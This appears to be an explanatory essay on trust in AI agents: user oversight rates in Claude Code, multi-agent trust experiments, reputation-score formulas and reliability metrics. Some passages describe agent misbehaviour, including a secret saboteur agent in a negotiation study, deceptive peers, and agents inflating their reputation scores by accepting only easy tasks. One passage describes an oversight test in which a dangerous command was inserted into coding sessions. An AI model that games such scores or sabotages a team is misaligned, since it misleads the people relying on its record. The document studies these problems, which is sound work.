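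Anthropic reads this as a steady build-up of trust, but notes that users may only be changing a default setting they dislike. People who reach 750 sessions also probably liked the agent from the start. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers, which suggests that they were still watching but had switched from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong. Counting only approvals would miss this oversight, and the higher interruption rate on its own could be mistaken for lower trust.

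The checking rate also depends on how practical it is to check. Among actions agents took through Anthropic's developer interface, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. This is more likely because approving every step becomes tedious as the steps multiply than because people trust agents more on harder work. Complex tasks may also come more often from experienced users.

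Users who know more about the task delegate more as well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude took about 5 actions in response to a typical instruction when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. Part of this gap comes from differences in the work. After adjustment for the kind of work, its value and several other factors, each step up a five-point scale of expertise was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from the bottom of the scale to the top.

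That extra reliance may well be justified. Sessions with users of at least intermediate expertise reached verified success 28 to 33% of the time, against 15% for novices. An agent can be more dependable in the hands of someone who gives precise instructions and notices mistakes, so the same level of reliance can suit one user and be rash for another. (Claude rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, so errors in its ratings could affect both.)

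Approval is weak evidence of trust once it becomes a habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. A better test is whether people stop harmful requests.

Anthropic ran such a test by inserting a dangerous command into coding sessions. The software vendor Hyrax reports in a blog post about the study that 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Overall, they approved 86% of the dangerous commands, not far below the 97% of all requests that people approve in ordinary use. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, but the company was arguing for its own feature. The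 testers may also have had less at stake than people working on their own projects.

Yet users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, according to Hyrax. They seem to read plans and wave through individual commands.

### A game in which checking costs a coin

With AI agents, an experimenter can erase all of an agent's memory of a teammate and see what difference it makes. Yujiao Chen did this in *Trust Between AI Agents*, using a game in which four agents try to escape from a room. Each agent gets one arithmetic puzzle, and the four answers together form the password. An agent knows only its own answer, though it can see which agents have endorsed an answer to each of the other puzzles.

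In each round, an agent can pass, volunteer a password, or pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently. A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random, so passing is also dangerous. Each agent that escapes scores the number of coins it has left.

Three of the four agents run on the model under test. The fourth, D, follows a script that determines when its answers are right. The others have to infer D's mistakes from conflicting endorsements or the death of a volunteer. For the baseline, Chen ran the same model without memory of earlier games. Models differ a lot in their general caution, so trust is indicated by how far a model's checking falls below its own baseline. The table gives the average number of checks per game, counting only games in which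 D answered correctly.

| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Memory, D wrong in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

GPT-5.1 almost stopped checking when D was reliable, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. But these totals include checks on every teammate. Claude Opus 4.6 made about 24% of its checks on D without memory and 12% with it, so its checks on D fell from about 1.2 to 0.2 per game, only 1.0 of the total drop of 3.5. The rest came from checking the other agents less, which were copies of the same model. The drop is therefore better evidence of trust in the team than of trust in D.

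A model might also check less because it has learned to save coins. Chen replies that such a model would check less regardless of D's record. This reply is convincing for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which checked as much as it did at baseline after a single early failure, but less so for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did the same total amount of checking with and without that failure.

The models also differed in which teammates they checked. After the early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% at baseline, while the two Claude models spread their checks across the team much as before.

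Chen also varied the timing of D's failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at D when D failed in games 1 and 2, but only 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 53% and 37%. Clustering the failures changed whom the agents checked, but the total number of checks hardly changed. Clustering didn't always increase suspicion, though. When D failed in games 4 and 5, after three good games, Opus aimed 27% of its checks at D, less than when the failures were in games 1 and 5. An early run of failures may matter more than clustering itself.

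In this game, trusting agents did well. GPT-5.1 had the highest score in every condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest, and 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. However, the rules penalise hesitation, and a game with harsher penalties for wrong passwords could favour the cautious model.

The samples are small, with five runs per model when D was always right and ten for each schedule of failures. Chen also describes the fall for GPT-5.4-mini as statistically significant in one place and not significant in another. More importantly, D's reliability was scripted and the puzzles were always simple arithmetic. The experiment therefore does not show how agents would treat a teammate that adapts to being checked, or whether they would still trust a teammate that had been reliable at arithmetic when it switched to legal research.

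### Recognising a reliable peer and using the knowledge

Language models can be quite good at working out whom to trust. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models five past rounds of answers from four peers, one of them much more reliable than the rest. The most capable models identified the reliable peer more than 85% of the time. In the method the paper is named after, the model writes a profile of its peers from the history alone, before it sees the current question. In a test with three deceptive peers, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on difficult science questions from 90% to as much as 100%, but the test had only 40 questions, so the gain was at most four answers.

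Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model relies on the record by swapping the peers' roles at the last moment, so that the peer with the good history gave a wrong answer and the one with the bad history gave a right one. A model that trusts the record should become less accurate after the swap, and the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash fell by more than 40% when it used the method. A small model that had learned from final answers alone lost only about 5 points on mathematics problems (86.5% to 81.1%), which suggests that it was mostly judging the answers themselves. Its accuracy fell to 48.7% when all its peers were wrong. Accepting a peer's answer can reflect conformity rather than trust in that particular peer.

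Knowing whom to trust doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents played twenty negotiation games in a row, with one agent secretly trying to prevent agreement. A deal needed four of the five votes, so the saboteur couldn't block one alone, and every game had a possible deal that met every honest agent's minimum demands. After each game, the agents scored one another's trustworthiness, and only these scores carried over to the next.

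By the fifth game of the main experiment, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments. But agents with scores alone never reached significantly more agreements than agents without scores. The honest agents often held out for better terms, even when they trusted the proposer and the offer met their minimum. When agents also received instructions on how to use the scores in proposing and voting, agreement rose by up to 23 percentage points, from 45.5% to 68.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

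Sarker and colleagues define the trust-agreement gap as the highest rate of agreement a model could reach with its existing trust scores, under any instructions, minus the rate it reaches now. Nobody can test every possible instruction, but any instructions that raise agreement give a lower bound on the gap. In one comparison, Grok agents with their scores alone reached agreement in 35.5% of games. Other Grok agents, given the same scores and additional instructions, reached it in 66.0%, so the gap was at least 30.5 percentage points.

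The instructions worked only when the scores were informative. When the researchers replaced the scores with a constant 0.5 or with random numbers, agreement did not rise significantly. Even accurate scores had a limited effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It formed the more accurate trust of the two models studied in detail, but it gained at most 16 points, and only in one of two settings.

### When one success raises hopes for the next task

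People rarely see an agent attempt every kind of task they might give it, so they generalise from the successes and failures they have seen. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another, across 79 kinds of task. People's inferences followed predictable patterns. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

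An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a weak model gets 95% of history questions and 20% of sums right, while a strong one gets 98% and 80%. People see the weak model fail at a sum, so they ask it only history questions. They see the strong model solve a difficult equation, assume it can handle ordinary sums, and ask it equal numbers of history questions and sums. The weak model then gets 95% right and the strong one 89%. If each success earns 1 point and each failure loses 9, people gain an average of 0.5 points per question with the weak model and lose 0.1 with the strong one, even though the strong one is better at both subjects.

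If a person can solve a hard equation, that is good evidence that they can add. The inference is weaker for a language model, whose abilities can be uneven in ways that surprise people. The models tested in 2024 are old, and newer ones may have fewer such gaps. But when people see fewer failures, they also have less reason to look for the gaps that remain.

### Whether the trust is deserved

A low checking rate does not indicate whether the trust behind it is deserved. In Chen's game, D was right every time in the reliable condition, so when models stopped checking, their trust could not prove misplaced. Zhou and colleagues' swap shows the harm such trust does when the track record no longer predicts behaviour.

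Trust makes it harder to learn whether an agent deserves it, because people who trust an agent check less of its work and may not find out how the rest turned out. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 10 of every 100 tasks. A wary user who checks all 100 finds all 10. A trusting user who checks 10 at random finds one on average, and may not discover the other nine for months, if ever. If both users reported the failures they knew about per 100 tasks, the same agent would seem ten times as reliable in the trusting user's report.

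## Turning a record of outcomes into a score

The success rate is the obvious way to turn a record of outcomes into a score, but it can mislead badly when the record is short, even if the user knows how every task turned out. An agent that has completed 3 out of 3 tasks scores 100%, while one that has completed 180 out of 200 scores 90%. Yet an agent that succeeds 70% of the time in the long run will complete all of its first 3 tasks about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.343).

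### The Beta score

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) presents a score for online marketplaces that accounts for the length of an agent's record. The agent's true success rate, p, is unknown, so the paper represents it with a probability distribution that starts broad and narrows as outcomes arrive.

Statisticians call the starting distribution the prior. Jøsang and Ismail use the uniform prior, under which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given p, a record with s successes and f failures, in a particular order, has a probability of p^s × (1 − p)^f. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this probability. Since the uniform prior is the same everywhere, the new distribution is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^f, which is a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. The score is the mean of that distribution:

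score = ∫ p^(s+1) × (1 − p)^f dp / ∫ p^s × (1 − p)^f dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and over that range the integral of p^a × (1 − p)^b is a! b!/(a + b + 1)!. Substituting this above and below the line makes most of the factors cancel, which leaves

score = (s + 1)/(s + f + 2)

So the uniform prior works like adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. They affect the score a good deal after 3 tasks and hardly at all after 200. Each interval in the table has a 95% probability of containing the true success rate.

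| Record | Success rate | Beta score | 95% interval | Score after one more failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tasks | none | 0.500 | 0.03 to 0.98 | 0.333 |
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.40 to 0.99 | 0.667 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.864 | 0.70 to 0.97 | 0.826 |
| 180 of 200 | 0.90 | 0.896 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.892 |

For a single task, a risk-neutral relying party needs only the score, because the expected gain depends only on the mean of p. The interval matters when the decision covers many tasks. Suppose a company wants to delegate a year's work, and each failure costs three times what a success earns. Delegating is then profitable only if p is above 0.75. After 18 successes in 20 tasks, the chance that p is below 0.75 is 7.5%, so a further trial may be worth its cost. After 180 successes in 200, the chance is less than one in a million.

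(Jøsang and Ismail work through a record of seven successes and one failure, which scores 0.8, and call this the most likely value. Strictly, 0.8 is the mean, and the most likely value is 7/8.)

The choice of prior matters when an agent's record is short. A marketplace whose agents complete 90% of their tasks on average could start each newcomer with nine imaginary successes and one imaginary failure. An agent that failed its first two tasks would then score 9/12, or 0.75, instead of 1/4 under the uniform prior. The prior based on the marketplace average is better if newcomers resemble the agents already there, but it makes their scores far too high if the marketplace has begun to attract much less reliable agents.

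### Forgetting old outcomes

The Beta score assumes that p stays the same. But when developers replace an agent's model or edit its instructions, old outcomes may no longer reflect how it behaves. To give older outcomes less weight, Jøsang and Ismail multiply the existing counts by a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, before adding each new outcome. All outcomes count equally when λ = 1, and only the latest counts when λ = 0.

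With λ = 0.9 and one outcome per period, the latest outcome has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. These weights add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the score never reflects more than 10 observations' worth of evidence, however long the record grows. For an agent that never fails, f = 0 and s approaches 10, so its score cannot exceed (10 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 11/12, or about 0.917.

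If a failure does 19 times as much harm as a success does good, delegating is worthwhile only when the success rate is above 0.95. No agent can score that high with this forgetting factor, which would have to be above about 0.944. A single failure also lowers the perfect agent's score from 0.917 to 0.833, and the agent then needs 16 successes in a row to get back above 0.90.

Scoring systems also need a rule for idle agents. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, in which both Beta parameters shrink by the same percentage for each round an agent is inactive. This leaves the score unchanged but reduces the amount of evidence behind it. For example, an agent with 18 successes and 2 failures has parameters of 19 and 3. At Johnson's rate of about 1% a round, 240 idle rounds reduce their total from 22 to about 2, the same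 as a newcomer's. The score is still 0.864, but one failure would now cut it to about 0.58, and a relying party could not tell this from the score alone.

### Moving averages

Several designs for AI agents use a simpler rule, the exponential moving average:

new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × latest result

This score discounts old results at the same rate as the Beta score with the same λ. It includes no imaginary outcomes, so the score of an agent that always succeeds climbs towards 1. It also keeps no count of results, so it doesn't show whether it is based on 3 results or 300.

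Choosing λ means trading responsiveness against precision. The table is for an agent whose true success rate, p, is 0.90. The typical fluctuation is the standard deviation of the moving average while p stays constant, √(p(1 − p)(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)). The last column shows how many outcomes it takes before the average can be expected to drop below 0.75 if the true rate suddenly falls to 0.50.

| λ | Highest possible Beta score | Typical fluctuation of the moving average | Outcomes before the fall shows |
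|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.917 | 0.069 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 0.955 | 0.048 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.021 | 47 |

With λ = 0.90, two failures in a row lower the average from 0.90 to 0.73, though an unchanged agent will sometimes fail twice in a row by chance. With λ = 0.99, the same two failures lower it only to 0.88, but real deterioration can go unnoticed for dozens of tasks. If the developer announces each new version, a relying party can do better than either setting by discounting the old record when the version changes.

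A moving average may also end up far from the agent's success rate. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 agents over 50 rounds in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. Each agent's reputation started at 0.5, and each result combined the work's quality and punctuality. On average, 86.8% of tasks succeeded and the mean quality was 0.82, but the final reputations averaged only 0.488, and the highest was 0.558.

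Qi and colleagues suggest that the reputations settled at a moderate level because the agents behaved alike and shared the work evenly. But an average that starts at 0.5 can fall to 0.488 only if the results added to it average less than 0.488, which is hard to reconcile with a mean quality of 0.82. Slow delivery doesn't explain the difference, because the quality figure already accounts for delay. Anyone who read 0.488 as a chance of success would have turned away agents that succeeded at most of their tasks.

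Other designers treat gains and losses differently. In *DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a good result raises an agent's reputation r by α × w × (1 − r), where w is a score that other agents give the work, and a poor result lowers it by β × w × r. *DRF* states that worse work lowers reputation more, but the printed formula has the opposite effect. With r = 0.8 and β = 0.5, a poor result that scores 0.4 lowers reputation by 0.16, one that scores 0.1 lowers it by 0.04, and one that scores 0 doesn't lower it at all. The formula may have been meant to multiply by 1 − w instead of w. Testing a published score on a few extreme cases before adopting it can reveal such problems.

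### Composite scores

A composite score combines outcomes with other evidence, such as who built the agent and how long it has been running. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (AGTP-TRUST; Hood, 2026) proposes a format in which each agent carries a signed trust score between 0 and 1. It is one person's proposal, not a standard, and was published as an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the body that develops internet standards.

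Hood names five dimensions of trust: provenance (how firmly the agent's identity is established), attestation (the strength of the technical evidence about how it ran), behavioural history, peer reputation and compliance with governance policy. Hood's sample agent has 0.95 for provenance, 0.80 for attestation, 0.70 for behavioural history and 0.85 for compliance, with no value yet for peer reputation. The unweighted average of these four values is 0.825, but the agent's trust score is 0.78.

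The difference is legitimate, because Hood lets each issuer choose its own formula, as credit bureaus do. But a reader can't work out what 0.78 stands for. Giving behavioural history 52% of the weight and dividing the rest equally would produce it, and so would many other weightings. Behavioural history also may not measure competence, because Hood's list for it includes overstepped permissions, overspent budgets and time in service, but no task completion rate. In a revision dated October 2026, Hood still calls the document an early working draft and leaves the formula to the issuer.

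The draft recommends using scores at most 24 hours old for read-only requests and 30 seconds old for payments. A score's age is counted from when the issuer computes it, so a ten-second-old score could be based entirely on last year's tasks.

Some issuers do publish their weights. Baba (2026), in *The Agent Trust Score*, describes how one marketplace scores agents out of 100:

- Verification, 30%: whether the marketplace knows the developer's identity, whether the code is open, and whether the agent's wallet appears in databases of known exploits.
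- Performance, 40%: completed tasks, disputes and uptime.
- Economic stake, 20%: tokens that the operator deposits, part of which the marketplace destroys if an arbitrator rules against the agent.
- Longevity, 10%: the age of the agent's identity.

An agent that scores 50 for performance and 100 for everything else gets an overall score of 0.4 × 50 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × 100 = 80. Baba suggests a score above 80 for critical work, so this agent would qualify if it scored 51 for performance. Even an agent with zero for performance could reach 60, which is above the filter of 50 for standard tasks. The stake shows that the operator has money and a reason to avoid losing it, but it doesn't show that the agent has succeeded in the past, and destroying the tokens does not repay the buyer.

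Hashgraph Online's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score*, a published method for scoring agents, models and tools, includes signals even less connected to an agent's record. It lists a weight of 2 for a model's parameter count and 1 for checks on real outputs.

*SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, uses only outcomes from the last 90 days. Browser tasks contribute up to 400 points and payment transactions up to 600. Stone multiplies the success rate by a volume factor to prevent a short, lucky record from earning a high score. For browser tasks, this factor is the number of tasks divided by 100, capped at 1.

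Below that maximum, the number of tasks cancels out, because s successes in n tasks give s/n × n/100 = s/100. An agent that completes 40 of 40 browser tasks therefore gets 160 points, the same as one that completes 40 of 100. Failures don't affect the score until an agent has attempted more than 100 tasks. The Beta score also keeps short, lucky records from scoring too high, but it separates these two agents, giving the first 0.98 and the second 0.40.

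### Should a breach of permission be averaged?

A weighted average is sound in principle, even though it lets good uptime make up for opening files without permission. If a success gains B, an ordinary failure loses L and a breach loses H, the expected value of a task is a weighted sum of the probabilities of those outcomes. But H depends on who is relying on the agent. If one task in 100 ends in a breach, the average loss from breaches is 0.1 per task when H is 10, and 10 per task when H is 1,000. Fixed weights apply the same H to everyone, as does a fixed cutoff for a "trusted" badge.

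Hood warns against simple averages for a similar reason and recommends letting a low value for provenance or attestation dominate the composite. Yet he places overstepped permissions under behavioural history, along with time in service, so a long uneventful record could offset them. (An agent whose record justifies suspension would get a score of 0.) Changing the formula may not help much either. If the marketplace in Baba's post multiplied its components, each raised to the power of its weight, the agent with half marks for performance would score 0.5^0.4, or 76 out of 100 instead of 80.

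A minimum for each component is a stronger safeguard, as long as it applies to the right quantity. Stone sets minimums for the number of tasks and the total score, but not for either success rate. An agent that completes all 50 of its payment transactions but only 25 of its 100 browser tasks gets 600 + 100 = 700 points, exactly enough for the tier that Stone describes as "proven performer".

Minimum levels also have drawbacks. One wrongly recorded breach can exclude a good agent, so the agent's operator needs a way to appeal. A short clean record also proves little, since after 50 tasks without a breach the Beta estimate of the breach rate is still 1/52, or about 2%.

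The other alternative is a profile, which reports the components separately and lets each reader weigh them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a particular skill or domain, such as translating legal documents. A profile can also show how often each kind of outcome occurs. With three possible outcomes and a uniform prior, the estimated probability of each is (count + 1) / (number of tasks + 3).

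If 200 tasks produced 170 clean successes, 27 ordinary failures and 3 breaches, the estimated probabilities are 171/203, 28/203 and 4/203. If a success gains 1 and an ordinary failure loses 1, delegating has a positive expected value as long as the loss from a breach is less than (171 − 28)/4, or about 36 times the gain from a success.

### Which tasks enter the record

Under nearly all these designs, agents can improve their scores by accepting only easy work, a problem Tomašev and colleagues warn about. Stone lists this tactic among the known ways to manipulate SwarmScore, but the formula counts every browser task equally. In Baba's marketplace, the completion rate covers only tasks the agent has started, so an agent can inspect a task and turn it down without lowering its rate.

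A correction is possible if someone has sorted the tasks by difficulty. Consider two agents with invented records:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 81 of 90 (90%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 85% |
| Agent B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 67% |

Agent B is better at both kinds of task, but has a much lower overall success rate because it takes mostly hard ones. To correct for this, a relying party can calculate a Beta score for each kind of task and weight the scores by its own mix of work. Agent A scores 82/92 = 0.891 on easy tasks and 5/12 = 0.417 on hard ones, and agent B scores 20/22 = 0.909 and 49/82 = 0.598. If half of the relying party's tasks are hard, the corrected scores are

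Agent A: 0.5 × 0.891 + 0.5 × 0.417 = 0.654

Agent B: 0.5 × 0.909 + 0.5 × 0.598 = 0.753

The order is now right, but the correction can't make up for missing data. Agent A has attempted only ten hard tasks, so the 95% interval for its success rate on them is wide, from 0.17 to 0.69. Someone other than the agent's operator also has to label each task's difficulty, preferably before the agent attempts it. Even then, an agent may pick the easiest of the tasks labelled "hard".

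Relying parties also distort the record, because they see outcomes only for the work they delegate. Suppose a company keeps giving an agent tasks only while its Beta score is at least 0.5, which means as long as it has no more failures than successes. An agent with a true success rate of 0.90 has a 10% chance of failing its first task, which would lower its score to 0.33 and end its work for the company. Including agents dropped after later failures, one in nine (0.1/0.9) eventually loses the company's work. Their scores may then stay too low because nobody collects the outcomes that would correct them, whereas a score that is too high tends to be corrected as the agent keeps working and its failures come to light.

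Failures also differ in severity. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up by rating each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through.

Jøsang and Ismail allow feedback on valuable transactions to carry more weight, so that trivial ones have little influence. How much this helps depends on the transaction value that counts as one observation. A hypothetical seller with 99 honest sales at $10 each has a Beta score of 100/101, or 0.99, if each sale counts as one success. If a sale of $135,805 counts as one observation instead, the 99 sales amount to $990/$135,805, or about 0.007 of an observation. The seller's score is then 0.502, close to the 0.5 a newcomer would have, which seems about right.

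Acting on a score can change how much a buyer loses if the agent fails. Under Stone's rules, an agent with 700 points that takes on a $1,000 job has only $440 held in escrow and can use the other $560 straight away. A higher score means less money in escrow, and so probably a larger loss for the buyer if the job goes wrong. The buyer therefore needs a higher chance of success to justify delegating, even though a higher score encourages less caution.

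### Agents without a history

Every design must give a new agent a score. The uniform prior gives 0.5, Qi and colleagues also start at 0.5, and Hood recommends between 0.40 and 0.60. A middling score is ambiguous because an agent that has failed 100 of 200 tasks also has a score of 0.5. AGTP-TRUST has a field for when the issuer computed the score, but none for the number of outcomes used to compute it.

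As Jøsang and Ismail point out, a participant with a bad reputation can change its name and start afresh, so the newcomer's score is the lowest that an operator willing to do this has to accept. With a uniform prior, a new name improves the score of any agent that has failed more often than it has succeeded. SwarmScore starts newcomers at 0, which removes the incentive to change names but treats an honest newcomer like an agent that has failed every task.

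This is the best argument for including verified identity and longevity in a trust system. Verification makes it harder for an agent to shed a bad record, and an agent that takes a new identity loses the age of its old one. Neither shows that the agent does good work. To discourage agents from shedding bad records, it would be better to require verification for entry than to award points that can offset poor performance.

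Newcomers also need a chance to build a record. Johnson's protocol sends their contributions to a queue for extra scrutiny and gives their votes the least weight. Lou and colleagues have the system try out agents it knows little about by adapting the "upper confidence bound" rule, a standard method for choosing between options with uncertain returns. Applying this idea to the Beta score means ranking agents by the top of their interval. A newcomer then comes first, at 0.98, followed by the agent with 18 successes in 20 tasks, at 0.97, and the one with 180 in 200, at 0.93. Ranking by the bottom of the interval reverses the order. Ranking by the top suits low-stakes tasks whose results someone will check, while ranking by the bottom suits tasks where a failure would do harm.

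### Whether the designers tested their scores

Hood, Baba and Stone do not report comparing their scores with agents' later behaviour. Stone acknowledges that SwarmScore does not measure honesty or safety and recommends using it alongside other signals. Jøsang and Ismail argue for the Beta score from statistical theory, which is sound if outcomes are independent and the success rate is stable. Checking whether an agent meets those conditions requires data.

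Most existing tests are simulations. In a simulation of Qi and colleagues' system, task success rose from 80% in the first round to 94% in the last. But the simulator set each agent's chance of success from its skills and workload, so reputation could affect the results only by changing which agent got each task. Qi and colleagues do not report whether agents with higher reputations later succeeded more often.

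Johnson simulated 100 agents of seven behavioural types, which voted on whether to accept contributions to a knowledge base. Giving more weight to agents with better reputations raised the precision of their decisions by 3.2 percentage points under moderate adversity and by 6.9 under stress. These gains are useful, but simulated agents with fixed behaviour are probably easier to predict from their past than real agents. Agents also earned reputation when their votes matched the eventual outcome, so the score partly rewarded agreement.

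Lou and colleagues tested their method with language models and report better performance on logical reasoning and programming tasks. Of these designs, theirs provides the most direct evidence that reputation can help in choosing agents. However, the result reflects the whole system, including the rule for trying new agents, and does not show that an agent with a reputation of 0.9 will succeed 90% of the time.

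A marketplace that stores its transactions could easily run the missing test. It would calculate every agent's score at the end of one month, then check whether the scores predicted the next month's results better than the agents' plain success rates did.

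## Testing reliability with repeated runs and audited results

A marketplace's records usually contain each job only once, so they can't show whether an agent would complete the same job again. Testers can find out by giving the agent the same task several times. They can also audit its recorded successes to check whether it did the work.

### Why one run per task is not enough

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks and each succeeds on 80. The first has a 0.8 chance of success on every task, while the second always solves the same 80 tasks and never solves the remaining 20. The second agent is much easier to plan around, even though both have the same success rate.

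Pass^k measures this difference. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If p_i is the agent's chance of success on task i and there are M tasks,

pass^k = (p_1^k + p_2^k + ... + p_M^k) / M

The erratic agent's pass^5 is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. The steady agent's is (80 × 1 + 20 × 0)/100, or 0.80. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced the measure in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

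A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It favours the erratic agent, whose pass@5 is 1 − 0.2^5, or more than 0.999, while the steady agent's is still 0.80. Which agent is more useful depends on whether the relying party can recognise a success. A programmer with good automatic tests can rerun the erratic agent until its code passes. A company whose agent issues refunds gets one attempt per customer, so it would do better to use the steady agent and have staff handle the 20 kinds of request that agent fails.

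Real agents can score very differently on the two measures. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks that each model attempted 20 times. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its pass^20 was only 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success rate (58.31%) but second by pass^20 (46.89%), just behind Claude Opus 5 (47.53%).

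These pass^20 figures are probably a little too high. They come from dividing a task's successes, c, by its attempts, N, and raising the result to the power k. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this method overestimates pass^k on average, because lucky runs raise (c/N)^k more than unlucky runs lower it. With five runs per task, the method would give the erratic agent an average pass^5 of 0.48 instead of 0.33.

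The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of k runs, chosen from the N, that contain only successes. When k and N are both 20, this is the share of tasks that the agent solved in all 20 runs. GPT-5.2 did so on 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%), compared with a published pass^20 of 11.75%.

An agent's average score can also stay stable across runs while its results on individual cases vary. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran the same mid-range model five times on 32 test cases. The model's overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than 1 point out of 100. Yet only 15 cases passed every time and one failed every time, while the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. The overall score stayed stable because the gains and losses on individual cases almost cancelled out.

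Pass^k assumes that attempts are independent, which they may not be in practice. If a website the agent needs goes down for an afternoon, many tasks will fail together. A test that restores the same working environment before each attempt can't show how often this happens.

### Dividing a test budget

A measured success rate is uncertain because tasks differ in difficulty and because the same task can turn out differently on each run. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources. Suppose a tester picks M tasks at random from some kind of work and runs each one N times. Let p be the agent's chance of success on a task, τ² the variance of p across tasks, and q the average of p(1 − p), which is the variance between runs of the same task. The variance of the measured success rate is then

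τ²/M + q/(MN)

Adding tasks reduces both terms, but adding runs reduces only the second.

The formula also shows why single runs can't distinguish the erratic agent from the steady one. The erratic agent has τ² = 0 and q = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, while the steady agent has τ² = 0.16 and q = 0. With N = 1, the variance is 0.16/M for both, so their results look alike however many new tasks the tester adds. Running each task a second time is enough to tell them apart, because the erratic agent's two results will disagree on about 2 × 0.16 = 32% of tasks and the steady agent's will never disagree.

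Testers who treat repeated runs as new tasks will be overconfident. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and got a success rate of 0.4825. The correct standard error was 0.073, but treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave 0.025, about a third of that.

They leave the question of how to divide a fixed number of test runs to future work, but their formula is enough to work it out. The table shows three ways to divide 400 runs for an agent whose chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so τ² = 1/12 and q = 1/6.

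| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error for this kind of work | Standard error for the tested tasks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| 80 | 5 | 0.038 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.068 | 0.020 |

If only the number of runs matters, the best way to estimate the average success rate is to run as many different tasks as possible once each. But a tester who does this learns nothing about pass^5, and a new task usually costs more than a new run, because someone has to write it and work out how to grade it. If preparing a task costs as much as R runs, the total cost is proportional to M(R + N). For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

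N = √(R × q/τ²)

With R = 50 and the values above, the best choice is √(50 × 2) = 10 runs per task. Real agents may need fewer runs. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks and found a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs. With those variances, the best choice would be about 4 runs per task.

This rule is for estimating an average. Someone who wants to delegate one important task should use most of the test runs to repeat that task. If the test tasks don't resemble the relying party's work, more runs will give a more precise estimate of the agent's reliability on the test tasks, but not on that work.

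### Four dimensions of reliability

Even a perfect pass^k would show only that an agent succeeds repeatedly under the same conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition of reliability, taken from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. Its four dimensions describe how an agent behaves, not what people think of it, as the dimensions in trust questionnaires do. The table gives one metric for each dimension, and 1 is always the best score.

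| Dimension | What it covers | Representative metric |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Getting the same result under the same conditions | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded |
| Robustness | Coping with reworded instructions, tool faults and changed data formats | Success rate with reworded instructions divided by the original rate, capped at 1 |
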